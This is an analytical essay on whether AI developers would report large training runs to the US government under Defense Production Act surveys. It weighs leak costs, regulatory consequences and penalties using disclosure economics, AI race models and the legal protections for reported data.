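# Confidentiality of reported AI training compute and firms' fear of leaks to competitors

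## What AI firms have been asked to report, and three reasons to hide it

Under compute reporting, a form of AI regulation, developers tell a government when they are training or planning to train their largest models, how big the training runs are, and how they protect and test the resulting models. The United States surveyed its leading developers in this way in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president compel firms to supply information about the industrial base. Later that year, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports permanent.

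A firm might prefer not to report its training compute for three reasons. The forms take staff time, a reported model may attract further rules, and competitors may eventually learn what the firm tells the government. A legal promise of confidentiality addresses only the last worry, so its value depends on how much of the firm's reluctance comes from fear of leaks.

### Compute as a measure and as a trigger

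Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). During training, a model adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A model with more weights needs more arithmetic for each piece of training data, so the total grows with both the number of weights and the amount of data. This makes training compute a rough measure of scale. It is also a rough measure of cost, because more operations require more chips or more time on the same chips, which the developer has to buy or rent.

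A compute threshold imposes a legal duty when a model's training compute exceeds a set amount, such as 10^26 operations. This appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes such a threshold as a proxy for a model's capabilities, but it is a loose one. The 2023 executive order that introduced the American threshold also set one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, evidently because the same amount of compute could be more dangerous in those models.

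The American rules also had a threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that rate would take a little under twelve days to reach the rules' other threshold, 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it, the same run would take about a month. In 2024, a cluster of that size would have needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

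In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs Defense Production Act industry surveys and administers export controls, estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that all of them were well-resourced technology companies, and that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. It expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, unless it raised the thresholds.

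### The 2024 survey and the rule that followed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The second was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster.

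On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), summarising remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, described the purpose as access to key information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies. In public, officials emphasised other aspects. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, talked about safety tests in an interview that month for Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024).

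Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, another law firm's briefing, reports that Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers. The responses are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were, and a reply is only weak evidence that a firm reported everything it was asked for.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, would have made the reporting an ongoing requirement. This was a new use of the law. The government had mostly used the DPA's information power for one-off assessments of an industry, as Bullock (2024) pointed out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*.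 BIS had carried out one such assessment of artificial intelligence in 1994.

Under the proposal, a US company, organisation or individual would have emailed BIS each quarter if it was conducting, or planned within six months, either of two activities:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations, where "training" included later fine-tuning as well as the initial run;
- the acquisition or development of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

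A notification due on 15 April, for example, would have had to cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the firm would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A firm with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

The questions are where most of the information lay. They had to cover:

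- current and planned training activities, including the physical and cyber protections around the training process;
- who owned and who held the model weights, and how the firm protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the firm had done in response;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

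The executive order also called for the location and total computing power of each large cluster.

The list does not include the exact amount of compute used to train a given model. Akin's summary says the order required firms to report the amount of computing power in use, but in the order's text that requirement applies to clusters. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would have had to notify BIS that the run would exceed 10^26, but not give the exact figure. The rule let BIS ask about topics beyond those listed, so it could have requested the figure afterwards, and it almost certainly would have.

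Several of the other items look more dangerous to leak than the compute figure. Six months of training plans would give a rival time to adjust its own releases. A description of the security around the weights would help a thief, and whoever copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it. Red-team results can include ways a model might help someone find software vulnerabilities or make biological weapons. A rival that finds out a run has passed 10^26 operations learns only that a leading developer is training a large model, which it had probably assumed. BIS called the information it would collect "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to gather and store it.

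A developer could object strongly to the whole package to protect its secrets but have little objection to reporting its compute alone, which makes the firms' attitudes harder to interpret.

### What remains in December 2026

The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The same document directed two White House policy directors to review agency actions under the revoked orders and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. The revocation did not by itself cancel the proposed rule, which cited both the order and the DPA as its authority. But the new reporting duty would have become section 702.7 of the Commerce regulations, and part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in the government's online code, eCFR's *Title 15*, on 20 July 2026. It is less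 clear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes little difference to developers because a proposed rule is not binding.

No general federal duty to report training compute appears to be in force, and newer federal measures deal with other matters. In October 2026 the White House told AI companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, but its statement specified no penalties (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). The government also runs a nominally voluntary review of new frontier models. According to Hess, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026), the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers ask about compute. Other ideas were still proposals when reported, including a June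 bill on dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026) and an advocacy group's October plan to make firms disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

However, the power behind the 2024 survey has outlasted the order. Part 702 still requires compliance with BIS surveys and has a section on the consequences of not complying. The president was still changing which department heads hold DPA powers in September 2026, in the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). BIS sent the January 2024 survey without an AI-specific regulation, and could presumably send another.

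### Three motives and two audiences

The first motive for hiding a run is to avoid the staff time and expense of preparing and filing a report, though this burden looks minor here. BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together, and Bullock described the duty as not much more than an email or two every few months. That understates the work of answering follow-up questions, which could have ranged widely and came with short deadlines. Even so, a company that can pay for 10^26 operations has enough money to cover the reporting.

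Regulatory consequences are harder to dismiss. The government may impose further duties or restrictions on a firm, or take enforcement action against it, because of what it reported. BIS openly wanted the information for policy decisions, including whether the government needed to act to make models safer and more secure. The law firm Freshfields expected the reports to inform later regulation, including export controls. BIS administers those controls, so the agency that would have received a developer's report could also restrict the developer's sales abroad. Commerce continues to use such powers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported a November 2026 rule that limits sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed nations and requires licences for five more countries. A promise of secrecy does not help a firm with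 this worry, because the firm fears what the government itself will do with the report.

The remaining motive is leak cost, the expected loss from reported facts reaching a competitor. It equals the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage, so a one-in-fifty chance of losing $500 million is a leak cost of $10 million. A confidentiality guarantee reduces the chance of a leak but does not reduce the damage. A firm can have more than one of these motives at once. For example, if newspapers published an alarming red-team result, the firm might face both a better-informed rival and a new law.

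A firm can also tell the regulator what it keeps from the public. Concealment here means keeping a reportable run from the regulator. A developer that publishes nothing about the size of its models may have answered the BIS survey in full, and Bullock noted in 2024 that the leading labs were already sharing some safety information with the government voluntarily. A firm that worries about rivals and trusts the government to keep a secret would likely report to the regulator and stay quiet in public. But public silence alone does not reveal the motive, because a firm that feared regulation would also stay quiet in public, knowing that regulators can see what it publishes.

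We can separate the motives by asking whether a firm would still hide its training compute if its report could never leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting would cost a developer $1 million in paperwork, $20 million in regulatory consequences and $10 million from leaks. Bullock notes that breaking the 2024 rule could have brought civil and criminal penalties, so suppose too that hiding carries an expected penalty of $25 million, counting the chance of detection. A firm that cared only about money would hide, because reporting would cost $31 million. If secrecy were guaranteed, reporting would cost $21 million and the firm would report. But if the regulatory consequences cost $40 million, the firm would hide even with that guarantee.

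No real report is guaranteed never to leak, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence, such as what firms request when they comment on a rule and how they behave when the protection of their reports gets stronger or weaker.

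## What economic theory predicts when a firm fears both its regulator and its rivals

Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled a similar problem, in which someone holds private information, can't lie about it, and chooses how much to reveal. The earliest models predicted that nearly everyone would reveal everything, and much of the later work is about why real firms don't.

### Why silence looks like bad news

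Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can make any true statement about the number, or none, and buyers can check the statement for free after the sale. Buyers should conclude that a silent seller has an empty box, because a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three" and charged more. A promise of at least six means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Sellers, even monopolists, therefore do best by stating the true number.

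Economists call this process unraveling. The seller with 100 apples labels the box to distinguish it from the others. That lowers the average number of apples in the unlabelled boxes, so the seller with 99 labels too, and so on down. In Grossman's model, laws that require disclosure therefore achieve nothing beyond what laws against lying already do.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. Milgrom's examples include a regulated firm and its regulator. In equilibrium the decision-maker is extremely sceptical and assumes that the firm withholds only unfavourable facts, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

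A regulator worried about large training runs will view a high compute figure unfavourably, so a developer whose run used half the threshold amount has a reason to say so. If every developer below the threshold does that, the ones that stay silent must be above it. A government would then hardly need a reporting law, because it could ask firms for their figures and assume that those that don't answer had the largest runs.

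This only works if the regulator can tell when a firm is holding something back, an assumption Milgrom made explicit. The buyer in his model can verify even a seller's claim to have reported everything, but a regulator usually can't. A company that sends no notification may be hiding a run or may not have one. If 10 out of 100 companies have a reportable run and five of them hide it, 95 companies are silent and only five of those are hiding a run. But if eight out of ten leading developers have a run and four of them hide it, six are silent and four of those are hiding a run, so a leading developer that stays silent is probably hiding one.

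Unraveling should therefore work better on a few famous laboratories than on the technology industry as a whole. It helps that the 2024 survey went to companies BIS had already selected. The proposed rule would also have helped, by requiring firms to confirm each quarter that they had nothing to add. A firm hiding a training run would then have had to lie rather than stay silent.

### When a rival is reading too

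Disclosure costs nothing in the apple example, but in 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosing. Accountants often interpret this as a proprietary cost, the harm a firm suffers when competitors read what it reveals. Unraveling then stops partway, because firms disclose only news above some threshold, and the threshold rises with the cost (Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

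Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100, each apple is worth a dollar, and labelling a box costs the seller $5. If sellers with fewer than t apples don't label their boxes, unlabelled boxes hold t/2 apples on average, so buyers pay t/2 dollars for one. A seller with exactly t apples gets t − 5 dollars by labelling and t/2 dollars by not labelling. These are equal when t is 10, so sellers with fewer than 10 apples don't label. If labelling costs $20, the threshold rises to 40 apples, and at $50 nobody labels.

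When labels are expensive, buyers don't assume that an unlabelled box is empty, so a seller with no apples gets the same price as a seller with nine. Similarly, outsiders know that an AI developer has a commercial reason to keep its training compute secret, so they don't assume the worst when it won't publish the figure. A firm whose real worry is regulation can therefore use commercial secrecy as an excuse.

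Richardson also describes a later result of Verrecchia's, that the disclosure threshold falls as the information gets more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more. A count of operations is about as precise as corporate information gets, so this result implies that a firm should be more willing to disclose its compute than, say, a loose account of its safety practices. But the result assumes a fixed cost of disclosure, and a precise figure is probably also more useful to a competitor. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) drops the assumption that the cost doesn't depend on what outsiders already know. In its model, the more the firm knows that others don't, the more it loses by disclosing. A developer would therefore lose little from a leak if everyone had already roughly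 guessed its scale, but a lot if the figure were surprising.

A fixed cost is a crude way to represent a competitor, because competitors react to what they learn. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, include the competitor in their model. A firm that knows its own prospects raises money from investors, and both the investors and a rival see the financing contract. Contracts that would impress the investors would also alert the rival. Earlier models had mostly predicted separating equilibria, in which strong and weak firms choose different contracts and so reveal which they are. With a rival watching, they found that all the reasonable equilibria are often pooling ones, in which strong and weak firms choose the same contract, so it doesn't reveal which they are.

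Their main result is that the reasonable equilibria maximise the firm's expected profit before financing costs, averaged over its possible prospects. In an invented example, a firm is equally likely to face strong or weak demand. If its rival knows which, the rival expands against a strong firm and retreats from a weak one, so the firm earns $70 million when demand is strong and $50 million when it is weak. If the rival can't tell, it does something in between, and the firm earns $95 million or $35 million. The average is $60 million when the rival knows and $65 million when it doesn't, so the firm pools. Investors then charge a strong firm more than they would if they knew its prospects, and a weak firm less, but these differences roughly cancel out.

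In that model, the rival always sees the contract. A confidentiality guarantee is meant to let the regulator read the firm's report while almost always keeping it from the rival. If it works, the firm no longer has to consider the rival's reaction and loses its reason to pool. It still has to consider the regulator's reaction. When a firm raises money, investors reward good news with cheaper capital, but a regulator who learns of a very large training run has no comparable reward to give, so the firm reports mainly to avoid the consequences of not reporting.

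### A rule for deciding whether to report

A simple rule combines these motives. A developer that cares only about money reports its training run if

B + R + pL < qF + C

where, with everything except the two chances in dollars:

- B is the paperwork burden;
- R is the regulatory consequences of the report;
- p is the chance that the report leaks to a competitor, and L is the damage if it does, so pL is the leak cost;
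- q is the chance that the government catches a firm that hides its run, and F is the penalty;
- C is the cost of concealment itself, including the trouble it causes inside the company.

The left side is what reporting costs and the right side is what hiding costs. Now suppose a confidentiality guarantee lowers the chance of a leak from p₀ to p₁. If qF + C is more than B + R + p₀L, the firm would have reported anyway. If qF + C is less than B + R + p₁L, the firm hides despite the guarantee. The guarantee changes the firm's decision only if

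B + R + p₁L < qF + C < B + R + p₀L.

This window is (p₀ − p₁)L wide, the amount by which the guarantee cuts the leak cost. Paperwork and regulatory consequences move the whole window up or down without changing its width. Even a strong guarantee can therefore be useless to a firm whose cost of hiding falls outside the window.

BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year, divided among 15 companies, is about 333 hours each. At an assumed $300 an hour, that is about $100,000 per company. Suppose a leak would cost the firm $100 million and the chance of one is 2 percent. The expected cost of a leak is then $2 million, twenty times the paperwork cost, and it would exceed the paperwork cost at any probability above about one in a thousand.

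Suppose a guarantee cuts the chance of a leak to 0.5 percent, which lowers the expected cost of a leak to $500,000. Suppose also that a firm that hides spends $500,000 on concealment and has a 20 percent chance of a $5 million penalty, for an expected cost of $1.5 million. The table varies only the regulatory consequences.

| Regulatory consequences (R) | Cost of reporting without the guarantee | Cost of reporting with the guarantee | What the firm does |
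|---|---|---|---|
| −$1 million | $1.1 million | −$0.4 million | Reports either way |
| $0 | $2.1 million | $0.6 million | Reports only with the guarantee |
| $0.5 million | $2.6 million | $1.1 million | Reports only with the guarantee |
| $1 million | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | Hides either way |
| $10 million | $12.1 million | $10.6 million | Hides either way |

R is negative in the top row because a report can also benefit a firm. It might give the firm a say in later rules, or lead to rules that burden smaller competitors more than the firm itself.

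In this example, a promise of secrecy no longer affects the firm's decision once R passes $900,000. That is a small sum for a company that trains models at this scale, and a single delayed product launch could cost more. Even a perfect guarantee against leaks would raise the limit only to $1.4 million, so a fairly mild fear of regulation is enough to make the promise irrelevant.

The government can also change the right side of the rule. To get a report from the firm in the bottom row, it would need a penalty of more than $58 million without the guarantee, or more than $50.5 million with it. The guarantee lowers the necessary penalty by $7.5 million, whatever the value of R. The two work best together here, because the penalty has to cover most of R before the guarantee can change the firm's decision.

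The value of the guarantee depends heavily on L, the firm's loss if a leak occurs. If a leak would cost $5 million, a 2 percent chance of one has an expected cost of $100,000, the same as the paperwork, and the guarantee saves the firm only $75,000. If a leak would cost $1 billion, the expected cost is $20 million and the guarantee saves $15 million. The loss from leaking a bare notice that a run will exceed 10^26 operations is probably around $5 million or less, while the loss from leaking a full answer to the 2024 questions could be much closer to $1 billion.

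### What the rule leaves out

Nobody has good numbers for the probability of a leak (p) or the loss it would cause (L), because leaks of such reports are rare or unknown and a firm has little evidence for estimating the damage. The firm's decision therefore depends on its own beliefs about both. A confidentiality guarantee that lawyers consider legally sound won't change that decision if the firm's executives expect the government's computers to be hacked.

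The chance of a leak and the damage it would do may also rise together, since thieves try hardest to steal the most valuable reports. Suppose nine reports in ten have a 1 percent chance of leaking and would do $10 million of damage, while the tenth has an 11 percent chance and would do $910 million. The average chance is 2 percent and the average damage is $100 million, as in the example above. But the average leak cost is about $10 million, five times the $2 million found by multiplying the two averages. The firm with the tenth report has far more to gain from a guarantee than an average firm, as long as the guarantee also holds against a determined thief.

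A competitor can also learn about a run that the firm never reported, for instance from an employee who changes jobs. If the chance of this is b, reporting adds only (1 − b)p to the risk. When b is one half, the leak cost in the example falls from $2 million to $1 million, and the guarantee is worth $750,000 instead of $1.5 million. The more likely a firm's secrets are to leak anyway, the less reason it has to worry about leaks from the government. The regulator may also learn about the run this way, which raises q and makes hiding even less attractive.

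The rule overstates the benefit of hiding because it assumes a firm that hides a run avoids the regulatory consequences altogether. If the government discovers the run, the firm pays the penalty and also faces the regulation, possibly in a harsher form. Hiding therefore avoids R only with probability 1 − q. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the point at which secrecy stops mattering rises modestly, from $900,000 to about $1.1 million. A regulator that discovered most hidden runs would move that point much more.

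A guarantee of confidentiality also lowers R somewhat, because some regulation follows from public alarm, and a report that never becomes public can't cause any. To lower the rest of R, the government would have to promise not to use the report against the firm, which would defeat much of the purpose of collecting it.

Finally, the rule covers only one firm at a time. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider several informed parties who communicate with the same audience. Under some conditions, when concealing is costly, one party's openness makes the others more open, because the audience will get closer to the truth anyway and concealing achieves less. When disclosing is costly, one party's openness lets the others stay quiet, because disclosing achieves less. Reporting compute and concealing it are both costly, so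 the theory doesn't settle whether one developer's openness would make others more open. The theory is also more relevant to a question that all the reports help answer, such as how large the biggest runs have become, than to the size of one firm's run.

### What rivals might do with the information

L is the damage a leak would do, which depends on how the competitor reacts. Some of the theory on this comes from models of how dangerous a technology race becomes when the racers know each other's positions. These models are about capability, and training compute is only a rough proxy for it.

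*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between zero and a maximum, then chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For two teams that each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster, and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability. It rises to 42 percent if each also knows the other's, because teams that can see they are close cut safety to get ahead.

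Whether private or public capabilities carry more risk depends on how hostile the teams are. If each team values the other's success half as much as its own and the maximum capability is 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when capabilities are private and 67 percent when they are public. The risk is still lowest, at 50 percent, when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, but a real developer would presumably know its own.

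Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, loosened the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model of races between states, luck also matters, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much. A lead of half a point wins about 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when it is 10. When capabilities are revealed, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, but rivals who discover that they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

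This means a leak could do a developer that reports its compute a lot of harm, a little harm or even some good. A rival might give up if the leaked figure shows the developer far ahead, but might spend more if it shows a close race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence against counting on the rival to give up. In its laboratory race, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They were playing a game with far less money at stake than a company would have, but the result fits the common worry that laggards take risks to catch up.

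The public's interest in secrecy can differ from the developer's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that could both slow down to avoid a shared disaster. If each firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys a product, slowing down together is harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before the other responds. But more openness isn't always better. An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes stopping irreversible and lets each firm doubt whether its rival is rational enough to stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to achieve, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection makes early stopping possible again. A confidential report to the government doesn't make firms more open to each other unless officials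 pass some of it on, and a firm that expected them to would raise its p accordingly.

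## What the Defense Production Act promises to keep secret

The government's promise to keep a firm's answers to a BIS survey confidential comes from a single sentence of the Defense Production Act, section 705(d). That sentence restricts who may learn what the firm reported, but not how the government may respond.

### The clause and its regulation

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4555, lets the president demand information under subsection (a). Subsection (d) protects that information if the president considers it confidential or the firm asks for confidential treatment. Nobody may then publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

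BIS's own regulation, section 702.3, protects firms a little more. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential information* (2015), BIS deems all survey responses confidential, so a firm doesn't have to ask for protection or prove that a leak would hurt it. A careful firm would still ask, because a request triggers the statute directly and the protection would survive if BIS rewrote the regulation. A request would also have helped under the 2024 proposal, because the regulation covers only survey responses, and a firm's quarterly email to BIS might not have counted as one.

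Section 705(d) punishes only willful disclosure, so an official who hands a developer's training plans to a rival commits a crime, but one who loses a laptop or falls for a phishing email probably doesn't. Neither the statute nor the regulation sets a standard for storing the reports, such as encryption or a limit on how many officials can open them. General federal rules on computer security apply, but section 705(d) gives a firm no way to enforce them.

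Published statistics can also reveal a firm's figures. BIS publishes industry assessments that usually combine many firms' survey answers, but few firms train models at this scale. Suppose three developers report runs that total 12 × 10^26 operations, and BIS publishes the total. A developer that reported 3 × 10^26 can work out that its two rivals' runs total 9 × 10^26, so at least one of them used 4.5 × 10^26 or more. With only two respondents, each would learn the other's exact figure. Section 705(d) has no rule about how many answers BIS must combine.

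### The national defense exception

The statute lets the president decide when the exception applies, and section 702.3 delegates that decision to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. The head of the agency that collects the reports therefore also decides whether to release them. Neither the statute nor section 702.3 requires the Under Secretary to warn the firm first, hear its objections or give reasons.

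The test is fairly strict, because the Under Secretary has to find that secrecy is bad for national defense, and a wish to inform public debate about AI might not be enough. But the Act defines national defense broadly. In *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Research Service quotes a definition that includes energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. An Under Secretary who wanted to warn power companies about a planned cluster could probably make a case under that definition.

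A firm could probably challenge the decision in court. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review most decisions by agency officials. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that this doesn't extend to the president's own decisions, so the delegation to the Under Secretary helps the firm. But judges are reluctant to overrule the executive branch on national defense, and a firm that got no warning would usually sue only after the information was out, when a lawsuit achieves little.

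### Who else may read a report

Section 705(d) doesn't mention other agencies, and its history can be read as either barring or allowing disclosure to them. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph about data that the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency, had collected from businesses. The paragraph barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed it in 1992. A firm could argue that "disclosed" in the section's main clause also covers transfers between agencies, since Congress used the word that way in the 1953 paragraph. The government could reply that Congress wouldn't have needed to mention other agencies in that paragraph if the main clause already barred such transfers.

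The government's reading seems more likely to win. The section lets officials demand information only after confirming that no federal agency already has adequate data, which implies some exchange between agencies. The Paperwork Reduction Act, the general law on government forms, also allows agencies to share what they collect where other law permits, and subjects the receiving agency's staff to the same penalties for unlawful disclosure. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. The Defense and Energy departments, at least, could therefore probably see a developer's report. Their staff would face the same penalties for disclosing it unlawfully, but more people would have the chance to leak it.

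Contractors raise a similar problem. The criminal penalty applies to "any person", which would include a contractor's employees, but section 705(d) doesn't bar BIS from using contractors. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because some of the largest developers also sell cloud computing and AI models to the government. A developer might want to know whether its report is stored on a competitor's servers.

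The statute has no exception for Congress either, but courts have generally not treated a transfer to a congressional committee as a public disclosure. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission give a subcommittee an oil company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves. The court presumed that the subcommittee would handle them responsibly. A firm would have little recourse if a member read out its compute figure in a hearing, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for what they say there.

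Section 721 of the same Act, which covers government reviews of foreign investment, answers these questions directly. It makes companies' filings confidential and lists who may still receive them, including Congress, other agencies and allied governments. Firms may find that list no more reassuring than section 705(d), but they can read it in advance.

### Using a report against the firm

Section 705(d) restricts publishing or disclosing the reported information, but an agency can use it without doing either. BIS could read a developer's answers, conclude that the developer's models need an export restriction, and write the restriction without revealing any figures. It could also use the answers to decide which firms to investigate, and subsection (a) lists enforcing the DPA among the reasons for collecting information. If prosecutors needed a report as evidence, they could ask a judge to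 keep it under seal.

Congress has made a stronger promise in the law governing the Census Bureau, which is also part of the Commerce Department. That law forbids using a company's census return for anything other than statistics and allows only the bureau's sworn staff to examine individual returns. A similar limit on compute reports would reduce the regulatory consequences of reporting for firms, as well as their expected losses from leaks.

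Until 1970, Section 705 also gave immunity from prosecution to individuals who had to testify after claiming their right against self-incrimination. Congress then replaced such provisions with a general immunity law. The old provision did not cover corporations, which have no right against self-incrimination.

Section 707 of the Act protects anyone who complies with a DPA order from liability for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud provider that told BIS about a customer's cluster could use this as a defense if the customer sued for breach of a confidentiality agreement. Section 707 does not protect firms against the government, whose 2026 threat to use the DPA against Anthropic relied on other parts of the Act.

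### Freedom of information requests

A competitor can ask for the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records without giving a reason. The agency must release the records unless an exemption applies, and two exemptions are relevant here.

FOIA's exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. That statute must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of material. Section 705(d) leaves some discretion but ties it to national defense, so it probably qualifies. A requester could object that it sets a criterion for releasing information rather than withholding it, and that it protects whatever a firm asks BIS to protect. Statutes passed since October 2009 must also cite exemption 3 by number, but section 705(d) dates from 1950 and doesn't have to. Section 721 explicitly exempts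 foreign-investment filings from FOIA, and industry commenters asked for the 2024 rule to be equally explicit.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. A trade secret is valuable because it isn't generally known, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. For other commercial information that firms had to submit, courts long asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), when it let the Agriculture Department withhold from a newspaper how much money each store took in from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is always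 necessary, but section 702.3 provides one.

This change helps AI developers, especially with their least sensitive information. Under the old test, a newspaper could have argued that nobody would be harmed by learning that a leading laboratory had done a training run above 10^26 operations. Now the firm mainly has to show that it kept the fact private, so a developer that publishes its training compute can't expect exemption 4 to cover the same figure in its report.

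FOIA exemptions normally allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, largely supplies that requirement by making it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and many other kinds of business information unless the law authorises them to. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the Act covers at least everything in exemption 4, so officials can't release such information at their own discretion. Offenders face up to a year in prison and must lose their jobs, whereas section 705(d) doesn't require dismissal. But a determination under the national defense exception would probably count as legal authorisation to disclose. The Act also doesn't cover most contractors.

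Firms are better protected against a FOIA request than against the government's own decision to disclose. A 1987 executive order normally requires an agency to notify a firm and consider its objections before releasing its confidential commercial information. The firm can also sue to block the release, as Chrysler did in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1979.

### What each side risks

Under the DPA, a firm that willfully refuses to answer and an official who willfully leaks the answer both face a fine of up to $10,000. The official, and any individual who willfully refuses to answer, can also be imprisoned for up to a year. Before 1992, the maximum fine for refusing was $1,000, a tenth of the fine for leaking.

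A court could impose a larger fine than section 705 specifies, because a general sentencing law raises the maximum for most federal crimes unless the statute creating the crime expressly opts out, and section 705 doesn't. For a crime that carries up to a year in prison, the maximum is $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. In principle, an official whose leak cost a developer $100 million could be fined $200 million, which is more than any official could pay.

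Even the higher limits are small for these firms. If a firm has a 20 percent chance of being caught, a $200,000 fine has an expected cost of $40,000, less than the roughly $100,000 that each firm might spend on reporting. Most of the $5 million penalty in the earlier example would have to come from other sources, such as lost government contracts, damage to the firm's reputation and its executives' fear of prison. Prosecutors could seek a much larger fine if they could prove how much the firm gained by hiding, but proving it would be hard.

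The government can also deal easily with an open refusal. Section 706 lets it ask a court for an order enforcing the Act, and the court can punish a firm that disobeys. Lying carries a heavier criminal penalty than refusing, with up to five years in prison for a knowingly false statement to a federal agency. The proposed quarterly confirmations would have exposed a firm that hid a training run to that longer sentence.

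Punishing the official does nothing to compensate the firm. Section 705(d) has no provision for damages, and the Supreme Court held in the Chrysler case that the Trade Secrets Act doesn't let companies sue under it. The Administrative Procedure Act can stop a disclosure, but it doesn't provide money afterwards. A firm would have to find another route:

- **A claim for negligence or misuse of trade secrets.** The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits against the government. After the Food and Drug Administration put a drug maker's manufacturing secrets on its website, an appeals court let such a claim proceed in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005).
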